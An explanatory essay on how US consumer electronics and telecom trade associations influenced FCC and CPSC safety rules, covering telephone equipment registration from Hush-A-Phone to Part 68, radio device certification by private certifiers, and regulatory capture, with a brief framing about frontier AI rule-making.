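# How consumer electronics and telecom trade associations shaped technology safety rules, and what carries over to frontier AI

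## Who the associations are and how technology safety rules are made

Competing firms fund trade associations to represent their shared interests. In American electronics and telecommunications, these associations lobby and write many of the technical standards that products follow, and some run programmes that test and approve devices. Two federal agencies oversee the phones, radios, televisions and batteries that their members make and sell. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates the use of radio, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) deals with products that injure people. Over a century, the associations have helped to write and run safety rules, but have also delayed them, offered substitutes for them and fought them in court. Lawmakers now face a similar question about how much of the rule-making for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI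 models at a given time, to leave to the firms that the rules would bind.

### The associations

A group of Chicago radio makers formed the Radio Manufacturers Association in 1924. *Our History*, by the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), says they were responding to "patent fights and looming legislation", so dealing with government was part of the association's job from the start. It added television to its name in 1950 and became the Electronic Industries Association (EIA) in 1957, according to CTA's *The Television Era* (2023). EIA's consumer group became a separately named association in 1995, according to CTA's *Digital Transformation* (2023), and cut its last ties with EIA ten years later. That association has been called CTA since 2015, when its president, Gary Shapiro (2015), wrote that the word "electronics" no longer described the whole membership. CTA now has more than 1,300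 member companies and runs CES, the annual electronics show.

CTA also has more than 150 standards, on subjects from closed captioning to the accuracy of heart-rate monitors, and over 1,100 people take part in its standards work. On its *Standards* page, CTA invites firms to join a committee to "influence the standards-setting process". Anyone except a member of the press may join. CTA members pay nothing extra, and other companies pay an annual fee based on their revenue.

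The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) represents makers and suppliers of communications equipment, and it too came partly out of EIA. TIA dates its formation to April 1988, when EIA's telecommunications group merged with an association of telephone suppliers. The suppliers' association had begun as a committee of the U.S. Independent Telephone Association, now USTelecom. Three of the five main associations therefore have linked origins.

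USTelecom represents broadband carriers and their suppliers. USTelecom's *Our Members* lists small local firms such as Darien Telephone Company alongside larger ones such as Frontier. On its recruitment page, the association promises priorities that "measurably impact your balance sheet". It favours what it calls light-touch regulation.

CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, began in 1984 as the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association and now uses only the initials. CTIA says its members include carriers, device makers, suppliers, and app and content companies. According to a profile published by GSA, a mobile suppliers' association, CTIA lobbies federal, state and local governments, coordinates voluntary industry practices and develops test plans for mobile devices.

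Seven technology chief executives started the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) in 1972, and it first campaigned against other large companies. It submitted a paper on IBM's conduct during the Justice Department's antitrust case, and it lobbied in the FCC inquiry that led the agency to make telephone carriers open their networks to computer services. Today it also runs a litigation centre that files briefs and challenges laws in court. Its record shows that the technology industry doesn't have a single interest, since a rule that costs one association's members money may open a market for another's.

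Testing organisations such as UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, are another kind of body. UL tests and certifies products for a fee and writes safety standards. Manufacturers are its customers, but it does not lobby on their behalf. Its separation from trade associations is less clear when standards are written. *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018), a Congressional Research Service legal analysis, lists UL among the private organisations that develop most voluntary standards, and notes that trade groups, research bodies and consumer advocates generally make up such organisations.

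### The two agencies

Congress created the FCC in 1934. Its power over devices comes from section 302 of the Communications Act, which authorises reasonable rules on their potential to interfere with radio, according to the Federal Register (2017) notice of an FCC order. A device interferes when its emissions disrupt another device's signals. The FCC uses the same approval system to enforce limits on human exposure to radio energy and to make phones work with hearing aids. Other bodies mostly handle burns, shocks and battery fires.

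The regulator is usually the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress established in 1972 to protect the public from unreasonable risks of injury. It oversees about 10,000 types of product, from cribs to television antennas. The law excludes cars, aircraft, boats, firearms, tobacco, pesticides, food, drugs, cosmetics and medical devices, most of which have their own regulators. The Congressional Research Service reported that the agency had about 560 employees and $126 million in fiscal 2017. By 2018 it had issued only about 40 mandatory rules and bans under its founding Act, most of them before 1981, when Congress told it to rely on industry's voluntary standards in most cases.

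On paper, the CPSC has up to five commissioners, no more than three from one party, and the President may remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump nevertheless fired three commissioners in May 2025, and an appeals court upheld the firings in September 2026, according to *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, 2026). The agency regained its quorum, the minimum membership for formal decisions, when a second new commissioner was sworn in on 8 September 2026. Its acting chairman describes its enforcement as record-setting in the agency's announcement, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). But *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (Consumer Reports, 2026) reports that former staff fear the agency is weaker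 than ever after more than a year of cuts.

### One gadget, from standard to sale

Long before a new speaker with a lithium battery exists, engineers from rival firms meet on a committee at UL or a similar body to agree how a battery pack should behave when overcharged and how a laboratory should test it. The document they write is a voluntary standard, a technical specification agreed in a private standards body, with no legal force of its own. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) cannot penalise a company merely for ignoring the standard, but it can count that against the company when deciding whether to act.

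A mandatory standard is a requirement set by a law or an agency, with legal penalties for breach. The speaker's radio has to meet one because FCC rules limit its emissions, but its battery may well not have to. Under the statute text in OpenJurist's *15 USC 2056*, the CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard whenever compliance would adequately reduce the risk and most firms are likely to comply.

Suppose the company builds the same speaker into a baby stroller. The Danny Keysar Child Product Safety Notification Act (text from govinfo) requires the CPSC to examine the voluntary standards for durable infant and toddler products and then issue mandatory ones. These must be substantially the same as the voluntary standards, or stricter if that would further reduce the risk. Once a private standard is adopted into law this way, violating it carries penalties, and the committee that wrote it has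 in effect written the first draft of a regulation. CPSC rules for children's products also require the company to have the stroller tested by an accredited third party.

The radio goes through a separate process, described in the FCC's *Approval Guide*. An accredited laboratory that the FCC recognises tests the radio. The company then applies for certification, which is approval by a body other than the product's maker, based on test results. For radio devices, that body is a private company that the FCC recognises to approve devices in its place, officially called a Telecommunication Certification Body. It reviews the application, grants certification and uploads the details to a public FCC database.

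The company can use a supplier's declaration for the speaker's ordinary digital circuitry, which emits radio energy only as a by-product. The declaration is the company's own statement that the product meets the rules, and it needs no outside approval. The FCC created the present version in 2017 by merging two older self-approval procedures. The company must still test the product, but it may use a laboratory without FCC recognition, it files no application, and no public database lists the product. It must have a responsible party in the United States who can produce the test report if the agency asks. FCC guidance reserves certification for the devices most likely to cause harmful interference. A mobile phone needs both procedures because it combines a transmitter with digital circuits, while a wired speaker with no radio could be sold on the declaration alone.

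A speaker with a cellular connection might also go through CTIA's private certification programme, which no FCC rule requires. In a presentation, CTIA (2014) listed the programme's purposes as happier customers, fewer returns and service calls, and a cheaper way for carriers to accept new devices. These are sensible commercial aims, and CTIA certification does not mean the same thing to a buyer as an FCC grant.

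The last step before sale is labeling, which has also been a subject of lobbying. TIA claims credit for the E-Label Act of 2014, which lets a device with a display show its FCC information on screen instead of on a sticker. If the speaker later starts to overheat, the company must report a substantial hazard to the CPSC immediately. The agency usually negotiates a recall, because an order generally requires a hearing and the company can then sue. It has bargaining power because it could still issue an order. A backstop works on the same principle. It is a rule, or a credible threat of one, that takes effect if a voluntary measure fails.

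A state legislature might want speaker batteries to survive a harsher test than the federal one. Whether it can require this depends on preemption, the displacement of state or local law by federal law. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and allows stricter state rules, while ceiling preemption bars states from requiring anything different or stricter. A CPSC safety rule acts as a ceiling for state regulators, who generally may not impose another requirement aimed at the same risk. However, the Act also preserves liability under state law, and the Congressional Research Service quotes a commentator who observes that many courts treat a CPSC rule as only a minimum when injured people sue.

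A voluntary standard generally does not preempt state law, so an association that wants to avoid fifty different state rules may have reason to seek a federal mandate it would otherwise resist.

### Capture and expertise

Two bodies of thought lead to opposite predictions about what happens to safety when trade associations help make the rules. The first comes from George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, whose *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They can do so because each company has far more at stake than each consumer. If a weaker rule saves each of five manufacturers $10 million and costs each of 50 million buyers one dollar, the totals are equal, but every manufacturer has reason to hire a lobbyist and no buyer does. Economists call the result capture, meaning a regulator's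 lasting tilt toward the industry it regulates, at the public's expense. Sam Peltzman, a later Chicago economist, refined the argument in 1976. Politicians need support from consumers as well as producers, so an industry seldom gets everything it wants.

Capture theorists sometimes predict strict rules, because established firms may welcome requirements that their smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. A strict standard may therefore be a sign of capture too.

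On the expertise view, associations supply knowledge that agencies lack and improve compliance. An agency with 560 staff overseeing 10,000 product types cannot know how every battery fails, but manufacturers can examine the units customers return. Firms are also more likely to follow a specification their own engineers helped write. TIA's work on a wiretap standard fits this view. After Congress passed a law in 1994 requiring telephone companies to be able to carry out lawful wiretaps, TIA led manufacturers, carriers and government agencies in writing the technical standard for doing so. The argument that associations work faster is weaker than it looks, because voluntary standards need consensus and can also take years.

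The same fact often fits both views. Ajit Pai joined the FCC in 2012, later chaired it, and has headed CTIA since April 2025, according to IIC's *Ajit Pai*. A capture theorist would say that the prospect of such a job makes regulators more lenient while they are in office. A defender of the expertise view would say that CTIA hired someone who understands spectrum policy. Pai spent several years at an investment firm between the FCC and CTIA, which somewhat weakens the capture reading, but a single career cannot settle the question.

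The disagreement is about whether the members' interests match the public's, which varies with the hazard. Faulty phones cost carriers money in returns and customer service calls, so CTIA has a strong reason to test for faults. When the harm falls mainly on outsiders, such as a neighbour whose flat burns, members have less reason to test unless lawsuits or regulators make them pay for it.

### Why the effect on safety is hard to measure

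A safety outcome is a measured change in harm or exposure to harm, such as fires, outages or thefts, rather than a change in the rules. Attributing one to an association's work requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without that work, which no one can observe. If lobbyists persuade an agency to drop a proposed rule, no one can count the injuries it would have prevented. If an association offers a voluntary standard and injuries fall, a mandatory rule might have cut them further, or might have come five years later.

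The injury counts also have gaps. The CPSC's main source has been the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which estimated national totals from a sample of emergency departments stratified by hospital size and location. The sample covered roughly 70 of more than 5,000 departments, and 14 states had no participating hospital, according to the CPSC release on the system's replacement. If a new charger sent 50 people to 50 different hospitals, and each hospital had a 70-in-5,000 chance of being in the sample, the chance that none of the cases appeared would be about one half (0.986 to the power 50). Real sampling is less uniform, but the agency itself concedes that the system was poor at spotting rare and fast-emerging hazards. The system also missed fires that injured nobody. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in its 1997 report *Consumer Product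 Safety Commission* that some of the death and injury figures the agency used to choose projects were incomplete or inaccurate.

In July 2026 the CPSC (2026) announced a modernised system. Senator Markey's office (2026) then published a letter objecting that the agency was pressing hospitals for patients' names, birthdates and addresses, though the agency had already said that participation would stay voluntary. Better coverage would help identify unsafe chargers, but it could also make figures from before and after the change harder to compare.

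The CPSC credits its own work with contributing to a decline in injuries from consumer products. It may be right, but the products have changed too. Federal law ended full-power analogue television broadcasts on 12 June 2009, during years when households were replacing heavy tube sets with flat panels. A comparison of injuries from falling televisions before and after that date would therefore combine the effect of lighter televisions with any effect of the rules. A better test would follow similar products under different rules over the same years.

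## Telephone equipment: from claims of network harm to registration

Telephones come close to such a test because for years the rules let AT&T connect its own equipment directly to the network but barred similar equipment from other makers. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company and its local subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, had a monopoly on telephone service in most of the United States. Another subsidiary, Western Electric, made nearly all the telephones. AT&T's tariff, the schedule of prices and conditions it filed with the FCC, banned other makers' equipment. Customers could not attach anything "not furnished by the telephone company", and could lose service if they did.

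AT&T justified its ban on outside equipment by arguing that such equipment could harm the network. A faulty device in one house might shock a worker repairing the line or put noise on a neighbour's calls, and some of these dangers were real. But the ban covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones, and it left AT&T as the only supplier.

### Hush-A-Phone

A small company began selling the Hush-A-Phone in 1921. It was a cup that snapped on to the telephone's mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. More than 125,000 went into use. The telephone companies told sellers and users that the tariff forbade it, and some distributors stopped selling it. Its maker complained to the FCC in December 1948. The FCC held hearings in 1950, heard final arguments in November 1951 and ruled for AT&T four years later.

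History of Computer Communications, an online history, recounts AT&T's argument that the Hush-A-Phone harmed everyone because anyone in the country might be on the other end of a muffled call. AT&T also claimed that the clumsy cup would lead users to leave more telephones off the hook, but the FCC found its objections on that point "largely conjectural". The FCC relied on sound quality instead. When a user pressed the cup to the face, the listener heard a somewhat distorted voice that was up to 13 decibels quieter, and the FCC counted this as a harm to the public.

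In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the decision. Judge David Bazelon pointed out that a caller could produce the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which nobody proposed to forbid. Only the two people on the call would hear the difference. He wrote that subscribers had a right to use their telephones in ways "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

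He added in a footnote that the procedure itself seemed unfair. AT&T could sell its own devices until the FCC ordered it to stop, while a rival had to wait for the FCC's permission. Even a weak safety claim could therefore help AT&T, as this one did by keeping a small competitor in legal proceedings for almost eight years.

### Carterfone and the protective devices

In February 1957 the FCC ordered AT&T to lift its ban on the Hush-A-Phone and any other device that did no harm. AT&T rewrote the tariff but still prohibited customers from using their own equipment to connect the telephone network to other communications systems, and the FCC let the new version take effect.

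Thomas Carter, who ran a small electronics company in Dallas, made a device of this kind called the Carterfone, which let someone on an ordinary telephone talk to someone on a two-way radio. An operator placed the telephone handset in a cradle, and a circuit switched on the radio transmitter whenever the telephone caller spoke. Carter sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, while telephone companies warned customers that they could be penalized for using one. He brought an antitrust suit, and the court left it to the FCC to decide whether the tariff was lawful.

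By now, rather than pointing to any particular fault, AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the system because it was responsible for the whole. It also argued that outside equipment would divide that responsibility and that outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC's hearing examiner partly agreed. He found the Carterfone harmless but thought a general ban was reasonable because of the risk to the network.

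In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC found no adequate evidence that AT&T had to exclude harmless devices to run its system. It said that telephone companies could revise their standards, and that people whose devices became obsolete would have to rebuild them or stop using them. It struck down the ban for all devices and held that the ban had been unlawful from the start. The United States Independent Telephone Association, now USTelecom, had supported AT&T, as it had in the Hush-A-Phone case. Trade associations from the oil and retail industries, whose members were telephone customers, had supported Carter.

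The Carterfone decision left telephone companies free to block harmful devices and to set reasonable standards, and AT&T used that freedom to require its own hardware between rival products and the network. The new tariffs took effect on 1 January 1969, according to History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I*. Customers could connect another maker's equipment, but only through a protective device that the telephone company supplied. With few exceptions, the company also had to supply the unit that did the dialling. Its own telephones needed no protective device. Objectors told the FCC that these terms defied the Carterfone decision. The FCC allowed the tariffs anyway in *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), over the dissent of Commissioner Nicholas Johnson, who had written the Carterfone decision six months earlier.

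### What the Academy's panel found

The FCC still had no independent account of how dangerous outside equipment was, so it asked the National Academy of Sciences for one. The panel included executives from AT&T and Bell Laboratories, as well as people from Xerox, the computer maker Univac and the Penn Central railway.

On the engineering, the National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) largely supported AT&T. Uncontrolled connection would be harmful, and the tariff's limits on signals had a sound technical basis. The panel examined four sources of trouble:

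- Hazardous voltages can injure people working on the line.
- Excessively strong signals can spill over into other people's calls.
- A line whose two wires are electrically unbalanced can pick up noise and pass it on.
- Faulty dialling signals can confuse the switches that route calls.

However, the panel also found that engineers could specify these harms precisely enough for people with normal technical skills to guard against them, so protection did not have to come from AT&T. The protective devices would work, but so would a programme of standards backed by properly enforced certification, provided it covered installation and maintenance as well as the equipment. The panel thought certification would give users more room to innovate without greatly holding back the telephone companies, but it left the choice to others because that choice depended on economic and social questions.

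The presence of AT&T members is a reason for some caution about the finding of harm, although independent manufacturers told the FCC much the same in 1999. The AT&T members' involvement makes the finding on certification more persuasive, since AT&T had an obvious interest in a finding that only its own devices were acceptable.

### Registration under Part 68

In 1975 and 1976 the FCC adopted a registration programme, known as Part 68 after its place in the agency's rules. Once a manufacturer showed that a model met the technical limits, the FCC registered it, and telephone companies had to let customers plug it directly into the network. Unregistered equipment could still connect through a protective device. The programme also covered the telephone companies' own equipment, although most of what was already in use was exempt.

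The limits protected against four harms:

- electrical hazards to telephone company staff
- damage to telephone company equipment
- malfunction of billing equipment
- worse service for anyone other than the device's user and the other party to the call

The last item sets the same limit as the Hush-A-Phone ruling. A telephone that made its owner hard to understand could pass, because only the two people on the call would suffer. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) explains that the agency left quality and performance to consumer protection law and the market, except where they affected the network.

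According to the same document, the first limits came largely from the telephone companies' internal standards, because few outsiders knew enough to write them. The rules therefore drew on AT&T's expertise, but AT&T no longer decided whose products passed.

Most of the companies that wanted this safety programme would have to meet its requirements themselves. When telephone companies challenged the programme in court, the Computer and Business Equipment Manufacturers Association, the Independent Data Communications Manufacturers Association and the North American Telephone Association intervened to defend it, and IBM filed in support. For them, a published test was much better than renting a competitor's hardware. The Bell companies, the United States Independent Telephone Association and several state regulators were on the other side.

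### The states

State commissions set local telephone prices, and they had kept basic home service cheap by setting charges for business switchboards and household extension phones above cost. Competition in equipment threatened that subsidy. North Carolina's commission proposed to ban customers' own equipment unless they used it only with facilities that carried no calls within the state. Hardly any customer could have complied, because the same telephone and line carried both local and long-distance calls. Nebraska's attorney general advised that FCC rulings did not control equipment used for calls within the state.

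Equipment makers asked the FCC to override such restrictions, and in 1974 it did, after hearing from 46 parties. State regulators, AT&T and the independent telephone companies' association all sued. In *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1976), the Fourth Circuit upheld the FCC by two votes to one. The Communications Act leaves in-state service to the states, but the court held that this covers only matters they can regulate without substantially affecting interstate communication, which excludes telephones used for both in-state and interstate calls.

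The challengers returned to court a year later to contest the registration programme itself, arguing that customers used the equipment for local calls more than 97% of the time. In *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), the Fourth Circuit held that jurisdiction could not depend on people's calling habits, and again upheld the FCC by two to one. On the subsidy, the majority said states could still raise money by charging more for services without competition, such as business lines.

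Judge Widener dissented both times. In 1977 he objected that ordinary households would pay for a change that mainly benefited manufacturers and large businesses. He cited an estimate by the state regulators' national association that letting customers connect their own equipment would cost consumers $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. He also cited the Bell System's estimate of $94 million in first-year registration costs. He said the FCC had not properly examined either figure. His complaint has some force, because the agency had confined the proceeding to technical questions and put the economic ones in a separate inquiry.

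Widener also had to explain why the telephone companies had lost so little revenue since 1969. He found it hard to see why customers would buy a telephone and then rent protective circuitry for it, when they could avoid that extra cost by renting the company's telephone. He meant this as a warning about future losses, but he also in effect conceded that the protective devices had been holding competition back.

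In this case preemption opened a market. The state restrictions were stricter than the federal rule, but their main purpose was to protect a source of revenue. The FCC also had a technical test to replace them, so preemption did not leave the network unprotected. By 2000 the agency reported that many suppliers sold basic telephones at extremely low prices, and that modems and other new equipment had been able to reach consumers by meeting the same federal test.

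### Handing the criteria to an industry council

The weakness of Part 68 was that it was slow to update. Each change to the technical limits needed a federal rulemaking, and some new products, including equipment for high-speed internet over telephone lines, reached the market only under waivers. In July 1999 the FCC held public meetings on the premise that industry might welcome reducing or abolishing the rules.

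Every part of the industry wanted to keep the protections, including TIA, the United States Telephone Association and the Information Technology Industry Council. The United States Telephone Association had opposed registration in the 1970s under an earlier name, and the Council was the successor to one of the manufacturers' associations that had defended it. Telephone companies also wanted the criteria to keep the force of law, since otherwise they would struggle to disconnect harmful equipment. The Texas Office of Public Utility Counsel, which represents consumers, argued for federal rules because damage to the network costs all its users money, not just the customer who plugged in the faulty device.

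The FCC kept the four harms in law and had industry turn them into technical limits. *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* (2001) replaced about 130 pages of criteria with a few pages of principles. Private standards bodies now write the criteria, and the Administrative Council for Terminal Attachments (ACTA) publishes them. The FCC presumes that published criteria are valid, but anyone can ultimately bring a dispute to the agency, which decides it afresh. Manufacturers show compliance through a private certifier or with a supplier's declaration.

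Two associations, TIA and the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), set up the council, ACTA, and became its sponsors. ACTA says that it makes no substantive decisions about the criteria, and that membership is open to telephone companies, manufacturers, laboratories and other interested parties, including consumer groups. TIA does more than sponsor the council, because it also writes the main technical standard that ACTA publishes. The council can vote to change sponsors every four years, and it announced in its *public notices* (2005) that it had unanimously decided to keep both.

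The FCC was relying on telephone companies and equipment makers having opposing commercial interests but both needing a working network. It also insisted on open drafting, and in its *Order on Reconsideration in CC Docket No. 99-216* (2002) it refused to accept standards developed by a method that sought consensus only after someone had written a draft.

Testing was more contentious. BellSouth, Verizon, UL and an association of independent laboratories wanted manufacturers that used a supplier's declaration to test at accredited laboratories. The laboratories stood to gain business from this, but the two large telephone companies did not. The association reported that 22% to 50% of products failed the volume-control test on first submission. That test concerns access for people with hearing loss, not harm to the network. The FCC replied, correctly, that manufacturers had to fix any failure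 before sale, but this assumes that a manufacturer testing its own product would find the failure.

There is little evidence of harm to the network since then. In its 2002 order, the FCC said it had long accepted tests from unaccredited laboratories "with few documented problems". This is reassuring about the first quarter-century of registration, but it is the regulator's own judgement, and it came too early to show much about the handover. ACTA audits filings to make sure they cite the correct criteria, but these audits do not check the telephones themselves.

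No one seems to have published a count of network-harm incidents from before and after 2001, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed. A large increase is less likely to have been missed, because telephone companies have engineers who can trace faults and would bear much of the cost. Mobile and internet calling make later comparisons harder, because fewer calls now depend on the copper network that the criteria were written to protect.

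## Radio device certification: from the FCC's laboratory to private certifiers

Radio rules depend heavily on testing devices before sale, because few complaints about interference reach the manufacturer. A telephone company can trace noise on a line to a customer's house, but someone whose television picture keeps breaking up usually can't tell which device in which neighbouring flat is causing it, and the device's owner may notice nothing wrong. The FCC used to approve devices itself, but private companies now do this, and the manufacturers choose and pay them.

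### What Part 15 protects

Part 15 of the FCC's rules covers equipment that emits radio energy without a licence. Wi-Fi routers and remote controls emit it on purpose, while computers emit it as a by-product of their circuits. A Part 15 device must not cause harmful interference to licensed users of the airwaves, including broadcasters, aircraft and the emergency services, and its owner must accept any interference it receives.

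*A Selective History of Part 15 of the FCC Rules*, published by In Compliance, traces the rules to a wireless remote control that Philco made for its radios. Philco believed the device needed no station licence. In November 1938, after studying it, the FCC allowed unlicensed transmitters whose signal was no stronger than 15 microvolts per metre at a distance of the wavelength divided by 2π. At 1,000 kHz, in the AM band, the wavelength is 300 metres, so the limit applied about 48 metres away. At ten times the frequency, it applied about 5 metres away.

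In the 1970s, the FCC received more and more complaints that computers were disrupting radio and television. Manufacturers had not been designing computers to meet any emission limit. The Computer and Business Equipment Manufacturers Association, which also defended the registration of telephone equipment in those years, led the industry's meetings with the agency. Most companies sent one engineer, while IBM sent two engineers and a lawyer. The association worked out limits and test methods, and the FCC based its rules of September 1979 on that work.

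The rules put commercial computers in Class A and home computers in Class B. A Class A machine is allowed to produce a field about three times as strong as a Class B machine (10 decibels more), since an office computer is usually further from anyone's television. The FCC later moved the starting dates to October 1981 for new equipment and October 1983 for older equipment.

The companies had the measurements and the agency had the complaints, so this arrangement is a good example of what the expertise view recommends. But the firms causing the interference also proposed how much of it to allow. In Compliance, a magazine for compliance engineers, gives no complaint figures from before and after 1981, so its account doesn't show whether the limits were strict enough.

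### How a phone gets approved

A recognised laboratory first measures the radio emissions from a phone's transmitter and checks the transmitter against the limits on human exposure. An accrediting body must reassess the laboratory at least every two years. CTIA's own programme covers the phone's battery.

The manufacturer then signs a statement that its application is true to the best of its knowledge, and a private certifier reviews the file. According to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), an order adopted in April, there are 39 certifiers, 23 in the US and the rest in seven countries that have mutual recognition agreements with the United States, under which each government accepts the other's test results or approvals.

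If a phone uses a technology without settled test methods, the certifier must get guidance from FCC staff before approving the phone. The order puts the wait at several months in one passage and two to six weeks in another.

An approved phone gets an FCC identifier, a company code followed by a model code, which anyone can look up in the agency's public database. In July 2026 the FCC required online marketplaces to list the identifiers of certified devices (LexBlog, 2026). A certification takes effect only once it appears in the database, so private certifiers still depend on a government system. CTA (2026) has asked the agency to modernise the database, partly so that certifiers can keep working through government shutdowns.

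After the phone goes on sale, its certifier may have to test it again, because each certifier must retest a sample of the products it has approved. The guidance sets the rate at 5% of the certifier's grants. Certifiers can't predict how many grants they will issue in a year, so in December some don't know whether they have met the quota. A certifier may ask the manufacturer for the test unit, which lets a dishonest manufacturer send one that it knows will pass.

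Many products skip most of these steps because their makers buy a radio module that is already certified. This avoids a lot of duplicate work, but an error in one module's test report can affect every product that contains the module.

Products sold on a supplier's declaration have no certifier, so no outside body has a duty to retest a sample of them after sale.

### Who asked for each change

Until 1996, personal computers needed FCC certification. IBM wanted the agency to let manufacturers verify their own machines, and the computer makers' association asked for a declaration process. That May the FCC created one, the declaration of conformity, which still required tests at an accredited laboratory.

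In the same period the consumer group of the Electronic Industries Association, the forerunner of CTA, petitioned for looser marketing rules. Since 1970 the FCC had generally barred companies from offering a radio device for sale before approval, with various exceptions. The group asked the agency to let companies advertise, demonstrate and sell any unapproved device to the public as well as to businesses, as long as they did not deliver it until it was approved.

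The FCC granted most of this in its *Revision of Part 2 of the Commission's Rules* (1997). Companies could now advertise and display unapproved devices with a warning notice, and could take orders from retailers and business users. The FCC refused to extend early sales to the public because it thought it could not police a system in which millions of people had bought devices that were still awaiting approval. It also refused a request from IBM and Northern Telecom to sell prototypes to testers and software developers, because manufacturers would struggle to recover any that broke the rules.

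The Association for Maximum Service Television, which represented broadcasters, accepted the advertising but opposed the early orders. It argued that a business that had already bought equipment would not wait months for engineers to fix a technical problem, and that manufacturers would come under intense pressure to ship too soon. The FCC disagreed, replying that its rules already allowed early orders for some digital devices and that it had no indication of abuse. The second point is weak evidence, since the agency would have known about early shipments only if someone had reported them.

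The broadcasters also asked the FCC to act on an October 1989 petition to investigate what was interfering with television reception. The agency said this was outside the scope of the proceeding, in which an industry petition to speed up sales led to a new rule.

A 1998 FCC order allowed private certifiers to approve radio devices. Manufacturers wanted faster approvals, but trade policy mattered too, because the same order implemented the recognition agreements the United States had signed that May with the European Union and Asia-Pacific countries. The first 13 certifiers were ready in June 2000. The FCC said that handing over applications would let it move staff to enforcement.

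By 2014 certifiers were issuing nearly all grants, and the FCC stopped issuing any itself. The best argument for the change, made by In Compliance and hard to dispute, is that a single government laboratory could not have handled the number of wireless products that followed the iPhone in 2007.

The 2014 order also let the FCC recognise, for the first time, accredited laboratories in countries without a recognition agreement, so testing could move to the countries where devices were made. In 2024, laboratories in the United States tested 3.6% of newly certified devices and those in agreement countries tested 12.5%, according to Sporton, a testing company. Laboratories elsewhere, mostly in China, tested the remaining 84% or so.

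In 2017 the FCC merged the declaration of conformity, which had required testing by an accredited laboratory, with another procedure to create today's supplier's declaration, which does not. A home computer that needed FCC certification in 1995 can therefore be sold today on its maker's own test and signature, provided it uses a radio module that someone else has certified. CTA calls self-approval a success, and in 2026 it welcomed the FCC's decision not to bring back accredited testing.

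### What the checks have found

There is no good estimate of how many approved devices break the limits. Until 2026 the FCC did not routinely publish what certifiers found when they retested products, and in April of that year it told its staff to start making significant failures public. The order's cost-benefit analysis includes about $770,000 a year in engineers' time saved by faster reviews, but no figure for non-compliant devices.

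In June 2026 the FCC began withdrawing recognition from SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, China, according to the agency's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026). The laboratory admitted copying data between test reports, often for completely different products, and blamed poor internal review. The FCC counted 33 affected identifiers, but three appear twice in its list, so the true number is 30.

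A certifier had reviewed and approved each of those products. Retesting might not have caught the copied reports either. If certifiers retested a random 5% of grants, they would have about a 79% chance of picking at least one of the 30 products (1 minus 0.95 to the power 30). But a retest shows only whether the device complies, and a device with a copied report may well comply. Comparing the reports would have revealed the copying, and the FCC already had them all because certifiers have to upload them. IPVM, which researches surveillance equipment, had told the agency in 2024 that catching evasion would require a more modern database.

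When the FCC does find an offence, it may be unable to punish it. In 2024 it proposed the maximum penalty for Eken, a Chinese maker of doorbell cameras, over false statements in its application. In that case it also described earlier fines against foreign companies that it had been unable to serve with legal papers in time. In its April 2026 order, the FCC endorsed calls for stronger enforcement and quoted its own 1998 promise to move staff to that work. Its need to repeat the point 28 years later suggests that it had not fully kept the promise.

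The payment arrangement gives testers a reason to be lenient. The FCC recognises about 600 laboratories, so a manufacturer that finds one too strict can go to another, and it can also choose among certifiers. But a laboratory that the FCC catches being lenient can lose its recognition, and with it this line of business. That penalty is severe enough to deter leniency if the risk of detection is high enough.

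There can also be little separation between a device's maker and its tester. In an argument about shipping costs, CTA told the FCC that suppliers "often manage testing and certification inside factories". The FCC considered barring certifiers from reviewing tests by laboratories under the same ownership, but in April 2026 it decided not to, at least for now. The Justice Department had warned that commercial relationships may discourage people in the industry from reporting problems, and the FCC responded by ordering a confidential reporting channel.

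One dishonest laboratory among 600 doesn't show that paid testers are generally unreliable. Manufacturers also have their own reason to get transmitters right, because a phone that strays from its frequency or drowns out its own receiver will annoy its buyer. They have less reason to limit the stray emissions of ordinary circuits, which mostly bother the neighbours, and these are the emissions that the FCC leaves to self-declaration. The agency reasons that such emissions are less likely to cause serious interference. This is plausible for any one device, but it doesn't account for the number of devices now in a block of flats.

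SGS, a large testing company, suggested that the FCC choose which products to audit, write to manufacturers directly and close the cases itself. This would keep the commercial relationship between certifier and manufacturer out of the checks after sale, where it probably does the most damage. CTA also wanted oversight to focus on testing and checks after sale, and wanted any certifier that approved products without proper tests to be investigated. The FCC agreed that it should take a more active part and ordered its staff to rewrite the 2022 procedures.

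### The ban on Chinese laboratories

The FCC has recently focused mostly on who owns the laboratories and where they are. In May 2025 it barred laboratories and certifiers controlled by companies or governments that it considers security threats, and it treated a 10% stake as control. By April 2026, 23 laboratories had lost or failed to obtain recognition under this rule. The agency also asked whether it should exclude whole countries.

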